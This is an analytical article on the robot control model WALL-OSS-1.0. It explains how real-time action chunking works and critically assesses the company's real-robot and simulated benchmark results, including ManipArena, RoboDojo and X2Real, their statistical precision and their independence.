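Much of the speed of Wall-OSS-0.5 comes from ordinary software engineering. The team found that the graphics card finished each small operation of a flow-matching step before the main processor could send the next one, so the card was idle much of the time. Because every step uses the same sequence of operations, the team recorded the sequence once and let the card replay it without waiting for the processor. The team also merged many small operations so that less data moved to and from memory. Together, these changes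 made the model about four times as fast.

The model's computation is only part of the delay. In Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 on a mobile robot, the model took 97 milliseconds, but the whole cycle took 139 because of the network connection, image resizing and other work. If WALL-OSS-1.0 had the same overhead, its 60 milliseconds of computation would become a cycle of about 102. The delay could be longer if robots have to wait for a shared graphics card, and up to 18 robots share one in X Square Robot's parcel sorting.

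### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

According to 爱范儿, WALL-OSS-1.0 uses real-time chunking (RTC) to compute the next chunk of actions while the arm is still moving. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced the method.

The delay in commands, *d*, is the computing time δ divided by the time between commands Δ*t*, rounded down:

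*d* = ⌊δ/Δ*t*⌋

At 50 commands a second, Δ*t* is 20 milliseconds, so a delay of 60 milliseconds covers three commands. The robot takes these three from the old chunk. By the time the new chunk is ready, its first three commands are out of date.

Switching straight to the new chunk at that point can cause a jerk. If the old chunk was taking the hand around the bottle on the left, the new one may go around on the right because it starts from different noise. The hand would then have to change direction abruptly. Such movements are rare in the training data, so the model may also handle the next situation badly. Averaging the two chunks instead would steer the hand into the bottle.

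RTC makes the new chunk continue the old one. The researchers compare this to filling in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. Suppose a chunk has 50 commands, the robot has carried out 25 of them when the next calculation begins, and the delay is three commands. The old chunk then overlaps with the first half of the new one:

| Commands in the new chunk | Relation to the old chunk | Weight of the old command |
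|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The robot carries out the old commands during the calculation | 1 |
| 4 to 25 | The old commands exist, but can still change | Falls from 0.89 to almost 0 |
| 26 to 50 | There are no old commands | 0 |

The software applies these weights at every flow-matching step. It first estimates the finished chunk *Â* with the same formula as in action-space supervision. It then compares *Â* with the old chunk and works backward through the network to find out how to change *x* so that the weighted difference shrinks. Finally, it adds this correction to the velocity:

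corrected velocity = *v* + *g* · (*Y* − *Â*)ᵀ *W* ∂*Â*/∂*x*

where *Y* is the old chunk, *W* contains the weights from the table and *g* controls the strength of the correction. The researchers limited *g* to 5, because a stronger correction made the chunks unstable when they used only a few steps.

Only the first three commands have to be fixed. The researchers added the weights for the next 22 because three commands are often too few to show which way the hand is going around the bottle. The weights decrease so that the robot can revise later commands more freely.

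A model like Wall-OSS-0.5 needs one more conversion because its targets are relative to the gripper's position at the start of the chunk. If the gripper has moved five centimeters forward since the old chunk started, "ten centimeters forward" in that chunk becomes "five centimeters forward" in the new one.

### Tests of real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine first tested RTC on 12 simulated tasks involving motions such as throwing, catching and balancing. They added random errors to the actions, so the simulated robots had to keep correcting themselves, and ran 2,048 attempts for each setting. RTC handled delays best, and its lead over the strongest alternative grew as the delay increased. Averaging successive chunks did poorly even without any delay, as one would expect if averaging two good movements can produce a bad one.

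They then used π0.5 to control a real two-armed robot on six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding assorted laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They tested the normal delay and delays 100 and 200 milliseconds longer. They ran ten attempts for each combination of task, method and delay, which came to 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

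The main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. RTC had the highest throughput at all three delays, and its throughput did not fall as the delay grew. When the robot paused to wait for each new chunk, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. With the averaging methods, the arms shook so much at both extra delays that the robot's protective stop switched it off.

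RTC completed tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the other method's time, which suggests that smoother movement led to fewer mistakes. The advantage was especially clear in lighting the candle, the only task in which the robot could not retry after a mistake.

The tests are convincing for long delays, but at the normal delay RTC's lead in throughput was not statistically significant. X Square Robot gives a computation time of 60 milliseconds for its model, which is shorter than that normal delay, so RTC may do little more in WALL-OSS-1.0 than remove short pauses, at least on tasks where nothing else in the scene moves. Launch coverage does not compare the model with and without RTC.

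RTC also makes each calculation longer, because the software has to work backward through the network at every step. This raised the computing time of π0.5 from 76 to 97 milliseconds. The 60-millisecond computing time that 爱范儿 mentions in the same sentence as RTC must therefore come from other improvements.

Physical Intelligence later avoided the extra work by simulating the delay during training, as described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The model receives the first few commands of a recorded chunk without noise and learns to generate only the rest. This teaches it to continue a movement that has already begun, so the software no longer has to correct its output. On a cardboard box task and an espresso task, this version matched the original in success and speed and reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

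The training-time version has drawbacks too. Developers must choose the range of delays in advance, and the model uses only the commands that are certain to run, whereas the original version also uses later ones, with gradually decreasing weight. Launch coverage does not specify which version WALL-OSS-1.0 uses. This could matter because the 21 milliseconds that the original added to π0.5 would be about a third of WALL-OSS-1.0's reported computing time.

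### Long delays and sudden changes

RTC works only if the delay is no longer than half a chunk, because the old chunk must contain enough commands to keep the robot moving until the new one is ready. For a chunk of 50 commands at 50 commands a second, the limit is half a second.

The original version starts to perform worse before it reaches that limit. In simulated tests by Black, Ren and colleagues, the training-time version did better at delays of two or more commands out of a chunk of eight, and the gap widened as the delay grew. The researchers think a longer fixed beginning makes it harder for the original version to produce a consistent continuation.

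Training for the delay does not prevent all failures. *FutureRTC* (2026) tested both versions on four groups of tasks with a delay of 15 commands. On average, the original succeeded in 77.5% of attempts and the training-time version in 77.9%. Both did worst on the group of tasks that took the most steps, succeeding just over 60% of the time. Results were better in the real-robot tests with π0.5, in which the robot could usually try again.

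Sudden changes in the scene cause a different failure. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the new chunk depends on old pictures and that commands already fixed cannot adapt. If a cup slides across a table at half a meter a second, it moves three centimeters in 60 milliseconds and 15 centimeters in 300. A robot hand can often still grasp the cup after it has moved three centimeters, but will probably miss it after 15.

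The reaction time also depends on how often the software starts a new calculation. In the example with 25 commands between calculations, someone might push the cup just after the cameras have taken their pictures. The cameras take the next pictures 25 commands later, and computing a response takes another three, so the robot reacts after 28 commands, or 560 milliseconds. If the software started each calculation as soon as it finished the last, the longest wait would be six commands, or 120 milliseconds. Simulated robots with RTC did better with more frequent calculations, but these take up more of the graphics card's time.

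The gradual weights may delay the reaction further, since they pull the new chunk toward a plan that the software made before the cup moved. That pull helps if the scene has not changed but does harm if the old plan is now wrong.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. VLASH estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk takes over, which neither version of RTC does explicitly, according to *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026). FutureRTC predicts how the robot's view will have changed by then. It bases this prediction mainly on the robot's own movement, so its developers expect it to struggle when people or other machines cause most of the change. *DynamicVLA* (2026), which deals with moving objects, starts each calculation as soon as the previous one finishes and discards commands whose time has passed.

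Most of these methods call the model continuously or at a fixed rate, even if nothing in the scene has changed. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes that events trigger the computation instead. A robot could then compute little while a cup stands still and respond quickly when someone pushes it.

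## Tests on real robots

X Square Robot published results from two tests of WALL-OSS-1.0 on real robots. In an open-ended test, robots attempted hundreds of tasks that the company describes as new to the model. In the other test, a benchmark called ManipArena, they attempted 15 fixed tasks that other models had already tried.

Testers can score an attempt by task progress, the percentage of points earned for its steps, or by success, whether the robot finishes the task. For putting a cup on a plate, the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* gives three points for pushing the plate to the center, two each for setting the cup upright, picking it up and placing it, and one for withdrawing the arm. A robot that drops the cup after picking it up earns seven of the ten points, so its task progress is 70%, but the attempt does not count as a success.

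### The open-ended test

The company ran 377 trials, according to ITBear. It averaged the results of trials that used the same instruction, which left 312 separate tasks. It sorted these into 47 clusters of similar tasks, covering eight task families and nine abilities. The mean score was 6.45 out of 10 and the zero-shot success rate was 55.1%, which corresponds to 172 of the 312 tasks.

There were only 65 more trials than tasks, so the robots attempted at least 247 of the tasks just once. That is a sensible way to test a wide range of tasks, but it gives little evidence of how reliably a robot can do any one of them.

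The two results together give a rough idea of how the failures happened. If every success earned 10 points, the successes contributed 0.551 × 10 = 5.51 points to the mean. The failed tasks must have supplied the rest, so their average score was

(6.45 − 5.51)/0.449 ≈ 2.1 points

If nine points were enough for a success, as in ManipArena, the failed tasks averaged at most 3.3 points. Either way, the robot typically failed early. It was more likely to miss the cup than to spill it after carrying it to the plate.

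The launch reports leave out how the company chose the tasks, who scored them, and which families of tasks the model did well or badly on. The announcement on 中金在线 calls the tasks completely new and never seen before but does not define "new", so it is unclear how much they differed from the training recordings.

### How precise the 55.1% is

Even a perfectly fair test has a margin of error, because a different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is

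margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.551 and *n* = 312, this is about 5.5 percentage points. But the tasks are probably not independent, since the company grouped them by similarity. A robot that can't grip thin handles may fail every task in a cluster of mug tasks, and five such failures provide little more information than one.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tasks:

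*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the average number of tasks in a cluster, here 312/47 or about 6.6, and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree. At ρ = 0 the tasks are independent. At ρ = 1 all the tasks in a cluster succeed or fail together, so the test really has only 47 results. The middle row uses an arbitrary value to show how quickly the margin grows.

| Agreement within clusters (ρ) | Effective number of tasks | Margin | Plausible range |
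|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 312 | ±5.5 points | 50% to 61% |
| 0.3 | 116 | ±9 points | 46% to 64% |
| 1 | 47 | ±14 points | 41% to 69% |

The true margin is probably between the extremes. These calculations assume clusters of equal size, and a few very large clusters would widen the margin.

The choice of tasks could matter more than any of this. If the testers had skipped 50 tasks because they looked too hard, and the robots would have failed them all, including those tasks would have lowered the success rate to 172/362, or 47.5%. There is no evidence that the testers did this, but a list of tasks fixed before the test began would rule it out.

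### What Wall-OSS-0.5 could do without fine-tuning

The zero-shot test of the predecessor, Wall-OSS-0.5, was smaller but is much better documented. The X Square Robot Team gave the model ten attempts at each of 17 tasks and reported task progress instead of success rates. Twelve tasks were "seen", meaning that they fell within the range of the pretraining data. The other five were "unseen", which the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* defines as tasks for which nobody had collected data in identical form on the same robot. These five also used new combinations of objects.

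| Task | Type | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sort colored blocks into trays | Seen | 100% |
| Sort fruit into trays | Seen | 96% |
| Put a ring on a pole | Seen | 86% |
| Pull a slack rope tight | Unseen | 82% |
| Put a cup on a plate | Seen | 64% |
| Pour beans from a bag | Unseen | 60% |
| Put toys in a basket | Unseen | 58% |
| Press a light switch | Seen | 55% |
| Put number cards in order | Seen | 54% |
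| Put flowers in a vase | Seen | 51% |
| Sort packages | Seen | 48.5% |
| Wipe a table | Unseen | 38% |
| Put a lid on a pot | Unseen | 30% |
| Feed paper into a shredder | Seen | 18% |
| Fold towels | Seen | 10% |
| Set a table | Seen | 9% |
| Plug in a charger | Seen | 9% |

The model did best when it had to recognize the right object and move it to roughly the right place. It did badly with cloth and anything that needed precise alignment. On the charger task, the robot scored 9%, or nine points out of 100 over ten attempts. Picking up the plug earns two points, so it did that at most four times.

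Average progress was 50.0% on the seen tasks and 53.6% on the unseen ones. The team cautions that the two groups were not equally difficult, so the higher unseen score does not mean that new tasks are easier for the model. The result is still encouraging, because a model that had only memorized its training tasks should have done much worse on the unseen group. The team also notes that open datasets in the pretraining mixture may contain related tasks, so it interprets the result as transfer of known skills to new scenes and objects and does not claim that the model learned entirely new skills.

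Scores on individual tasks varied widely during training. Progress on pouring beans went from 50% to 19% to 13% and back to 50% at successive checkpoints, and package sorting fell from 68.75% to 48.5% between the last two. Some of this may be real forgetting and relearning, but with ten attempts per task, some must be due to chance. The average over the five unseen tasks is particularly unreliable, since a 20-point change on one task moves it by four points.

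WALL-OSS-1.0 had a mean score of 6.45, or 64.5%, compared with overall task progress of 51.1% for its predecessor. This suggests an improvement of about 13 points, although the tasks were different and may have been easier or harder. The new model's 55.1% is a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the predecessor's 51.1%.

### How ManipArena works

ManipArena avoids that problem by giving every model the same tasks. *ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 tasks, 15 at a table and five that require a mobile robot. Only the tabletop tasks count toward the score of 1,500. Ten of these, such as pouring water or inserting a plug, mainly test execution. In the other five, the robot first has to work out what to do, for instance by reading a card that shows the order in which to press colored buttons.

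The robot attempts each task ten times, and each attempt earns up to ten points:

15 tasks × 10 attempts × 10 points = 1,500 points

An attempt counts as a success if it earns at least nine points. A model's share of the points can be much higher than its success rate. In the researchers' baseline test, a single π0.5 model fine-tuned on all 15 tasks earned 42.7% of the points, but its success rates across the tasks averaged only 24%.

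Participants in the competition run their model on their own server. The organizers operate the robots, send the model camera images and the robot's state, receive movement commands in return, and score the results. Participants must use one model for all 15 tasks.

The organizers also provide 10,812 training demonstrations, about 500 for each task, which operators recorded by teleoperation. The objects and their positions vary by design. Both the recordings and the tests take place in a booth with green walls and fixed lighting, so that changes in daylight cannot affect the results.

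### Whether ManipArena is independent

X Square Robot helped to create ManipArena, although ITBear calls it a third-party benchmark. The company described itself as a founding partner in a March press release (X Square Robot, 2026). Sun Yat-sen University and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi started the project, which became a competition at a workshop of CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference.

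The paper lists X Square Robot as one of four institutions behind the benchmark. Six of the paper's 18 authors are also listed as contributors to Wall-OSS-0.5, including the company's founder, Wang Qian, and its chief technology officer, Wang Hao. All the tasks use the company's robots, and the tests run on the same four tabletop machines that the operators used to record the training data.

The scores may still be accurate, and the universities' involvement makes ManipArena more credible than a purely internal test. But the company's models do have an advantage. X Square Robot pretrains them partly on recordings from its own two-armed tabletop robots, whereas Physical Intelligence developed π0.5 on other machines. During fine-tuning, π0.5 therefore had to adapt to the robot's arms and cameras as well as learn the tasks.

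The competition results would be somewhat more trustworthy if the organizers ran the robots and did the scoring. ITBear reports only that X Square Robot supplied the results, so it is unclear whether the organizers tested WALL-OSS-1.0 this way.

### What 1,101 points means

WALL-OSS-1.0 scored 1,101 of 1,500 points. The company reports this as 70.8% more than a multi-task fine-tuned π0.5 and 52.5% more than Wall-OSS-0.5. Dividing by 1.708 and 1.525 recovers the scores of the other models:

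π0.5: 1,101/1.708 ≈ 645 points

Wall-OSS-0.5: 1,101/1.525 ≈ 722 points

The three scores are 73.4%, 43.0% and 48.1% of the maximum. WALL-OSS-1.0 leads π0.5 by 30.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 70.8%. The relative figure is larger because it measures the lead against π0.5's low score. Scores of 171 points for WALL-OSS-1.0 and 100 points for π0.5 would give about the same relative gain, even though both models would be nearly useless.

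For the earlier model, Wall-OSS-0.5, X Square Robot reported the lead over π0.5 in percentage points rather than in relative terms. The "17.5%" in that report is the difference between 60.5% and 43.0% task progress, a relative lead of about 41%. The lead over π0.5 grew from 17.5 to 30.4 percentage points with the new model, though comparing the headline figures of 17.5% and 70.8% could suggest that it had quadrupled.

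WALL-OSS-1.0's lead of more than 450 points over π0.5 is too large to be due to chance. If the score of a single attempt typically varies by four points around its average, the total over 150 independent attempts would typically vary by about 50 points, and the difference between two models' totals by about 70.

The score also can't come only from tasks that were already easy. The best results on each task from Wall-OSS-0.5, DreamZero and π0.5, including versions of π0.5 fine-tuned separately for each task, add up to about 1,006. WALL-OSS-1.0 scored 95 points more than that, so it must have set new highs on several tasks. Per-task scores would show whether it improved on the hardest ones, such as pouring water and packing a pencil case, where none of the earlier models reached 30%.

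### Whether the model had seen the tasks before

The company's comparison seems to put its own model at a disadvantage, since π0.5 had been fine-tuned on the tasks and, according to 爱范儿, WALL-OSS-1.0 had not. A model that wins under those conditions would seem to be much better at controlling movement in general.

The size of WALL-OSS-1.0's advantage depends on its pretraining data. The ManipArena demonstrations are openly available and come from X Square Robot's own machines, and the company trained the model on both open datasets and its own recordings. If the pretraining data included these demonstrations or similar ones, the model would have learned the tasks in pretraining instead of in fine-tuning.

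The predecessor, Wall-OSS-0.5, had probably trained on at least one of ManipArena's 15 tasks. The X Square Robot Team listed putting a ring on a pole among that model's "seen" tasks. The new model's training data probably still include it, so "without fine-tuning" is a safer description of the ManipArena result than "zero-shot".

It would still be impressive if one model could do these tasks, along with many others, without separate training for them. ITBear points out that the company has not disclosed whether the two models used comparable data and computation. A fairer test would remove all demonstrations of the 15 tasks from the pretraining data, or at least fine-tune both models on the same demonstrations.

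### Why Wall-OSS-0.5 has two scores

Wall-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5% task progress on 15 tasks in its own report in May, but the launch comparison in November implies about 48% on the same tasks. The task names in the report differ from ManipArena's, but the descriptions match one for one, and so do the points where both sources give the scoring steps. All 15 scores for the DreamZero baseline are identical to those that Sun and colleagues published in March, as are 14 of the 15 for the π0.5 baseline. The exception is stacking cups in a triangle, for which π0.5 has 18 points instead of 14.

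| ManipArena task | Wall-OSS-0.5, fine-tuned | π0.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Match blocks to colored patches | 96 | 42 |
| Put a ring on a pole | 91 | 60 |
| Put fruit in a basket | 86 | 94 |
| Find headphones and put them in a basket | 82 | 73 |
| Put a spoon in a bowl | 80 | 43 |
| Put objects in a basket | 74.8 | 37 |
| Sort objects by shape | 68 | 63 |
| Put glasses on a rack | 66 | 87 |
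| Stack cups in a triangle | 58 | 18 |
| Put items in the right drawers | 52 | 7 |
| Plug in a power cord | 50 | 21 |
| Match pairs of objects | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| Pour water | 25 | 19 |
| Pack a pencil case | 18.5 | 16 |
| Press buttons in order | 16 | 13 |
| **Total** | **907.8** | **644.5** |

The π0.5 total of 644.5 matches the 70.8% figure, since 1,101/644.5 = 1.708. The company evidently compared its November model with a baseline score from the spring instead of testing π0.5 again. Using Sun and colleagues' own total of 640.5 would raise the lead to 71.9%, so the one changed score makes little difference.

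The company did not calculate the new model's 52.5% lead from Wall-OSS-0.5's total of 907.8 points, which would have given a lead of 21%. The November comparison most likely used Wall-OSS-0.5 without fine-tuning, so that both of the company's models were tested the same way.

In the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, 11 of the 17 zero-shot tasks also appear in a fine-tuning experiment with 19 tasks. Average progress on those 11 rose from 53.7% before fine-tuning to 67.0% afterwards, a gain of 13.3 points. The two ManipArena scores differ by 12.4 points, about what one would expect if only one of them came from a fine-tuned model.

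However, if Wall-OSS-0.5 had scored 722 without fine-tuning, it would have beaten the fine-tuned π0.5 straight out of pretraining. The team did not mention this, though it would have been a striking result for a report mainly about pretraining, so there is reason to doubt that the score was achieved without fine-tuning.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 186 points. ManipArena's rule that one model must do every task is also a weaker explanation. It might have lowered the score if the 60.5% had come from 15 separately trained models, but in the 19-task experiment a single model learned every task and averaged about 66% on nine of those 15 tasks.

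The missing explanation affects how much better the new model appears. The 52.5% would be a fair measure of progress in pretraining if neither model was fine-tuned. For someone already using a fine-tuned Wall-OSS-0.5 for these tasks, the relevant gain is 21%, and the new model apparently achieves it without fine-tuning.

### Unfamiliar objects and places

Neither ManipArena nor the predecessor's test gives much evidence of how well a model works in unfamiliar surroundings. ManipArena uses a green booth to remove differences in background and lighting, which makes it easier to find out why a robot failed. But a model that does well there could still struggle in a cluttered kitchen with different lighting.

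The benchmark includes only limited tests with new objects. For each task, the first four attempts use familiar objects in varied positions, and the next four change features such as color or shape within the range of the training data. Only the last two can introduce an object absent from the training data, such as a black plastic spoon after training with steel and children's spoons. Eight tasks have no new kinds of objects. If all eight are tabletop tasks, new objects appear in 14 of the 150 attempts, and a model could fail all 14 and still earn 1,360 points.

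A model can therefore have a good total score and still have serious weaknesses. In sorting headphones, the multi-task π0.5 averaged 10 out of 10 points with familiar headphones but 0.5 with white neckband headphones, which differed from the training examples in both type and color. DreamZero averaged 6.7 with the familiar headphones and 4.5 with the white ones. When the organizers moved the basket in another task, the π0.5 models' scores fell by 44% to 57%, while DreamZero's fell by 8%. These results come from ten attempts per task, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drops are large. X Square Robot has not published the same breakdown for WALL-OSS-1.0, though it would be one of the most direct tests of the company's main claim.

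Fixed benchmarks also lose value as developers get used to them. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) warns that repeated testing on the same objects and scenes can encourage overfitting, where a model gets better at the test but not in general. The paper proposes a fixed procedure for generating random scenes and tasks, so that laboratories could compare models without using the same objects and nobody could practice the exact test in advance. X Square Robot had access to ManipArena's tasks, robots and scoring rules before the benchmark was public, so overfitting is a greater concern for it than for most participants.

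The open-ended test is better suited to showing that a robot can handle something new, because it has over 20 times as many tasks and the company presumably did not practice them. But outsiders don't know what the tasks were or where the robots attempted them. If all 312 took place in the company's own test rooms, the result would be evidence about new requests and objects but not about new places. Tests in a few dozen homes or offices that the company had never entered would show how well the robots handle new places, even with far fewer tasks.

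### What a 45% failure rate means in use

A robot with the reported success rate would fail at 44.9% of new tasks. In a home where people gave it 20 new tasks a day, someone would have to deal with about nine failures. Many household jobs also consist of several tasks in a row. If a job needed five tasks and each had an independent 55.1% chance of success, the robot would finish the whole job only 5% of the time:

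0.551⁵ ≈ 0.05

Trying again could help a lot. If each attempt had the same independent chance, a robot that was allowed three attempts would succeed 91% of the time:

1 − 0.449³ ≈ 0.91

This is optimistic because failures tend to repeat. On one ManipArena task, inserting a cable, DreamZero earned exactly three points in eight of ten attempts, apparently because it got stuck after the same step each time. At the other extreme, a robot might always succeed at 55% of tasks and never at the rest, which would give the same success rate but make retrying pointless. The open-ended test can't distinguish these possibilities because the robots attempted most tasks only once. Repeating 50 of the tasks ten times each would give a much better idea of how useful the model is.

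The harm also depends on the kind of failure. Failed tasks had a low average score, which suggests that the robot often got stuck early. That is usually safer than dropping a full cup halfway to the table, and a person can do the task instead. But an early failure can also do damage if the gripper knocks the cup over on its first approach, and the published scores don't show what the robots broke or spilled.

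A success rate of about 55% on new tasks is enough for research, demonstrations and jobs where a person is nearby and mistakes do little harm. A robot that sometimes succeeds can also collect its own examples for further training. A robot left alone in a kitchen would need a much higher rate, or at least a reliable way to detect failures and ask for help. X Square Robot trains WALL-OSS-1.0 to judge whether a movement was correct, but neither real-robot test measured how often it detects its own mistakes.

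## Simulated tests and the comparison with general-purpose models

On a real-robot benchmark such as ManipArena, someone has to reset the table after every attempt. A simulator resets automatically and can run many attempts at once, so developers can run thousands of them. X Square Robot reported simulated results for the WALL-OSS-1.0 family on RoboDojo, which university researchers created, and on its own benchmark, X2Real. On X2Real, the company also compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that people mostly use for text and code.

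### How RoboDojo works

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks all use a two-armed robot at a table and fall into five groups. For each group, the table shows the best score among 30 models as of 3 July 2026 and the score of human experts who steered the simulated robot with virtual reality equipment.

| Group | Tasks | What the robot has to cope with | Best model | Humans |
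|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | New backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter | 14.1 | 90.1 |
| Precision | 8 | Tight tolerances, such as tubes that fit into narrow holes | 18.3 | 68.1 |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Many steps in a row, such as sorting a table full of objects | 25.7 | 83.6 |
| Memory | 6 | Earlier events, such as an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt | 13.4 | 75.3 |
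| Open | 8 | New instructions that call for familiar skills | 2.0 | 85.1 |

Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they measure task progress. A model makes 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total, and the researchers trained most models three times to see how much the results varied. The overall score is the average of the five group scores:

overall = (*G* + *P* + *L* + *M* + *O*)/5

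Each memory task therefore counts twice as much as each generalization task, because the memory group is half as large.

Developers can train their models on 3,500 demonstrations, about 21 hours of recordings. There are 100 for each task in the first four groups and none for the open group.

The July scores were low. The leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 13.1 overall with an average success rate of 8.8%, while the human experts scored 80.4 and succeeded 76.0% of the time. π0.5 came third with 11.4. Unfamiliar scenes lowered scores the most. On the generalization tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 in standard scenes but 1.6 when the researchers changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter.

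### What first place means for the Lite version

The Lite version of WALL-OSS-1.0 ranks first in RoboDojo's "single-model track", according to the company's announcement on 中金在线, which gives no score. In July, RoboDojo had one simulation ranking for all models, so the organizers have presumably divided it since. Judging by its name, the track is for single networks that perform every task, rather than separate networks for different tasks or systems that combine several models.

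The ranking's leader has changed quickly. In late August, 雷峰网 reported that the Chinese company 原力灵机 (Dexmal) had taken the lead. In October, 机器之心's *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026) presented PrismWAM, a world-action model from a team at Tsinghua University, as a front-runner. The organizers update the ranking continuously, so the Lite version's lead is best read as its position at launch on 23 November.

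RoboDojo has stricter rules than most robot benchmarks. Under the July version, a verified entry must run on the organizers' system and pass an extra check on hidden scenes, and its developer must release the weights and code. Companies cannot fund or run the official evaluation. X Square Robot had not released the weights of WALL-OSS-1.0 at launch. If Lite's weights were also unreleased and the July rules still applied, Lite's result would not yet have counted as verified.

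Even a verified first place would be little evidence for the company's main claim. RoboDojo supplies demonstrations for 34 of the 42 tasks, so a model can do well by learning from them efficiently. A model could beat July's best score by ten points and still reach less than a third of the human level. Lite's score in the open group would be more informative than its rank, because those tasks have no demonstrations of their own and the best model in July scored 2.0 on them.

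### X2Real, the company's own simulator

X Square Robot presented X2Real in October. According to the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), X2Real has 44 tasks that test reasoning, such as reading instructions and remembering earlier events, and manipulation, such as using tools and coordinating two arms.

Each task consists of steps worth ten points in total, and a step counts only once the steps it depends on are complete. Suppose a robot has to put a bottle in a drawer and then close the drawer. It may pick up the bottle before or after opening the drawer, but it earns points for putting the bottle inside only once it has done both. It keeps the points for a completed step even if it later undoes the result.

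The company recorded the training demonstrations in a simulated copy of ManipArena's green booth. It tests models in an in-distribution setting, which is similar to the training data, and an out-of-distribution setting, which changes the backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces. For some tasks, the out-of-distribution setting also changes the objects, grippers, camera positions and table height.

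ITBear lists these total scores from the launch:

| Model | Developer | X2Real score |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | X Square Robot | 67.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.74 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Ant Group's robotics company | 40.94 |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 37.75 |

The numbers are probably average task progress, which is given on the same scale in the technical report. ITBear says the comparison used one standard but does not say whether the scores come from the familiar or the unfamiliar setting, and the choice of setting could change the result considerably. In the technical report, the company tested Astra only in the unfamiliar setting. It also tested an internal model, wall-oss-preview, which scored 67.3 in the familiar setting and 56.6 in the unfamiliar one.

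The preview model's score in the familiar setting is almost the same as WALL-OSS-1.0's 67.55, and its score in the unfamiliar setting is only about three points above Astra's 53.74. If the launch comparison used the familiar setting for WALL-OSS-1.0 and the unfamiliar one for Astra, the easier setting could account for most of the 14-point lead. If all four launch scores come from the unfamiliar setting, WALL-OSS-1.0 improved on the preview model by 11 points and its lead is real. The company could show which is the case by publishing both scores for each model.

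Some complete failures also don't show up in the averages. The preview model put a cup on a plate in 90% of attempts in the familiar setting but never in the unfamiliar one. Its success rate for opening a door fell from 90% to 2.5%. But π0.5 and DreamZero also failed every attempt at the cup task in the unfamiliar setting, so that version of the task may be very hard.

X Square Robot has an advantage on X2Real, as it does on ManipArena, because it designed the tasks and recorded most of the main training data on simulated versions of its own robots. It also fine-tuned all four robot models in the technical report, including the preview model, on X2Real demonstrations. Unless it changed the procedure for the launch, the score of 67.55 is a fine-tuned result, not a zero-shot one.

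### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

To check the simulator, the company fine-tuned Wall-OSS-0.5 on real demonstrations only and compared its results on eight ManipArena tasks with those on simulated copies. The correlation was 0.84 for task progress and 0.74 for success rates, where 1 would mean that real scores rise in exact proportion to simulated ones. On the five easier tasks, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.96, respectively.

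The three precision tasks lowered the result. The real robot put glasses on a shelf in 70% of attempts and the simulated one in none. Even in an easier task, the simulated robot typically needed many tries to pick up a spoon that the real one picked up at once. It could miss the spoon and try again, but a failed attempt with the glasses could fold their legs and leave the model in a situation it had not learned to handle.

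Eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% range for a correlation *r* from *n* independent pairs comes from

tanh(atanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

For *r* = 0.84 and *n* = 8, the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.97. The test also used only one model, so it shows that tasks that are easy in the simulator tend to be easy in reality. It doesn't show whether a model that beats another in the simulator also beats it on a real robot, which is what a ranking depends on.

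Studies that compare several models or training methods disagree about how well simulated results match real-world ones. *H2RBench* (2026) compared four ways of learning from human demonstrations on four tasks and found correlations of 0.97 and 0.89, depending on the training data. NVIDIA reports that its RoboLab simulator ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena, a real-world benchmark. But *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found only a weak correlation across nine models and six tasks. The gaps between simulated and real results were largest for tasks that required precise alignment or complex contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

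RoboDojo's own results fall in between, with a rank correlation of about 0.58 across the ten models that appear in both its simulated and its real-robot rankings from July. π0.5 was first of the ten in both, but InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on real robots. Some disagreement is natural because the real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones. Overall, a simulator can separate strong models from very weak ones, but a lead of a few points may not carry over to real robots. Lite's first place and WALL-OSS-1.0's X2Real score are therefore weaker evidence than the tests on real robots.

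### A general-purpose model at the controls

A VLA outputs dozens of closely spaced commands at a time. X Square Robot used a simpler method to connect Astra to the simulated robot. Astra reasoned about the camera images and output one target at a time, consisting of a position and orientation for the gripper and a command to open or close it. A separate controller moved the arm there before Astra output the next target. To pick up a cup, Astra might output a point above the rim, then a lower one, then close the gripper and output a higher point. The company ran ten attempts in each of the 44 unfamiliar environments, or 440 in total.

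Astra used a very high reasoning setting, so it could reason at length before each command. The simulation very likely paused while it did so, because X2Real advances in steps and requests a decision from the model between them. The tests therefore did not penalize Astra for being slow or reward WALL-OSS-1.0 for computing its movements in under 60 milliseconds.

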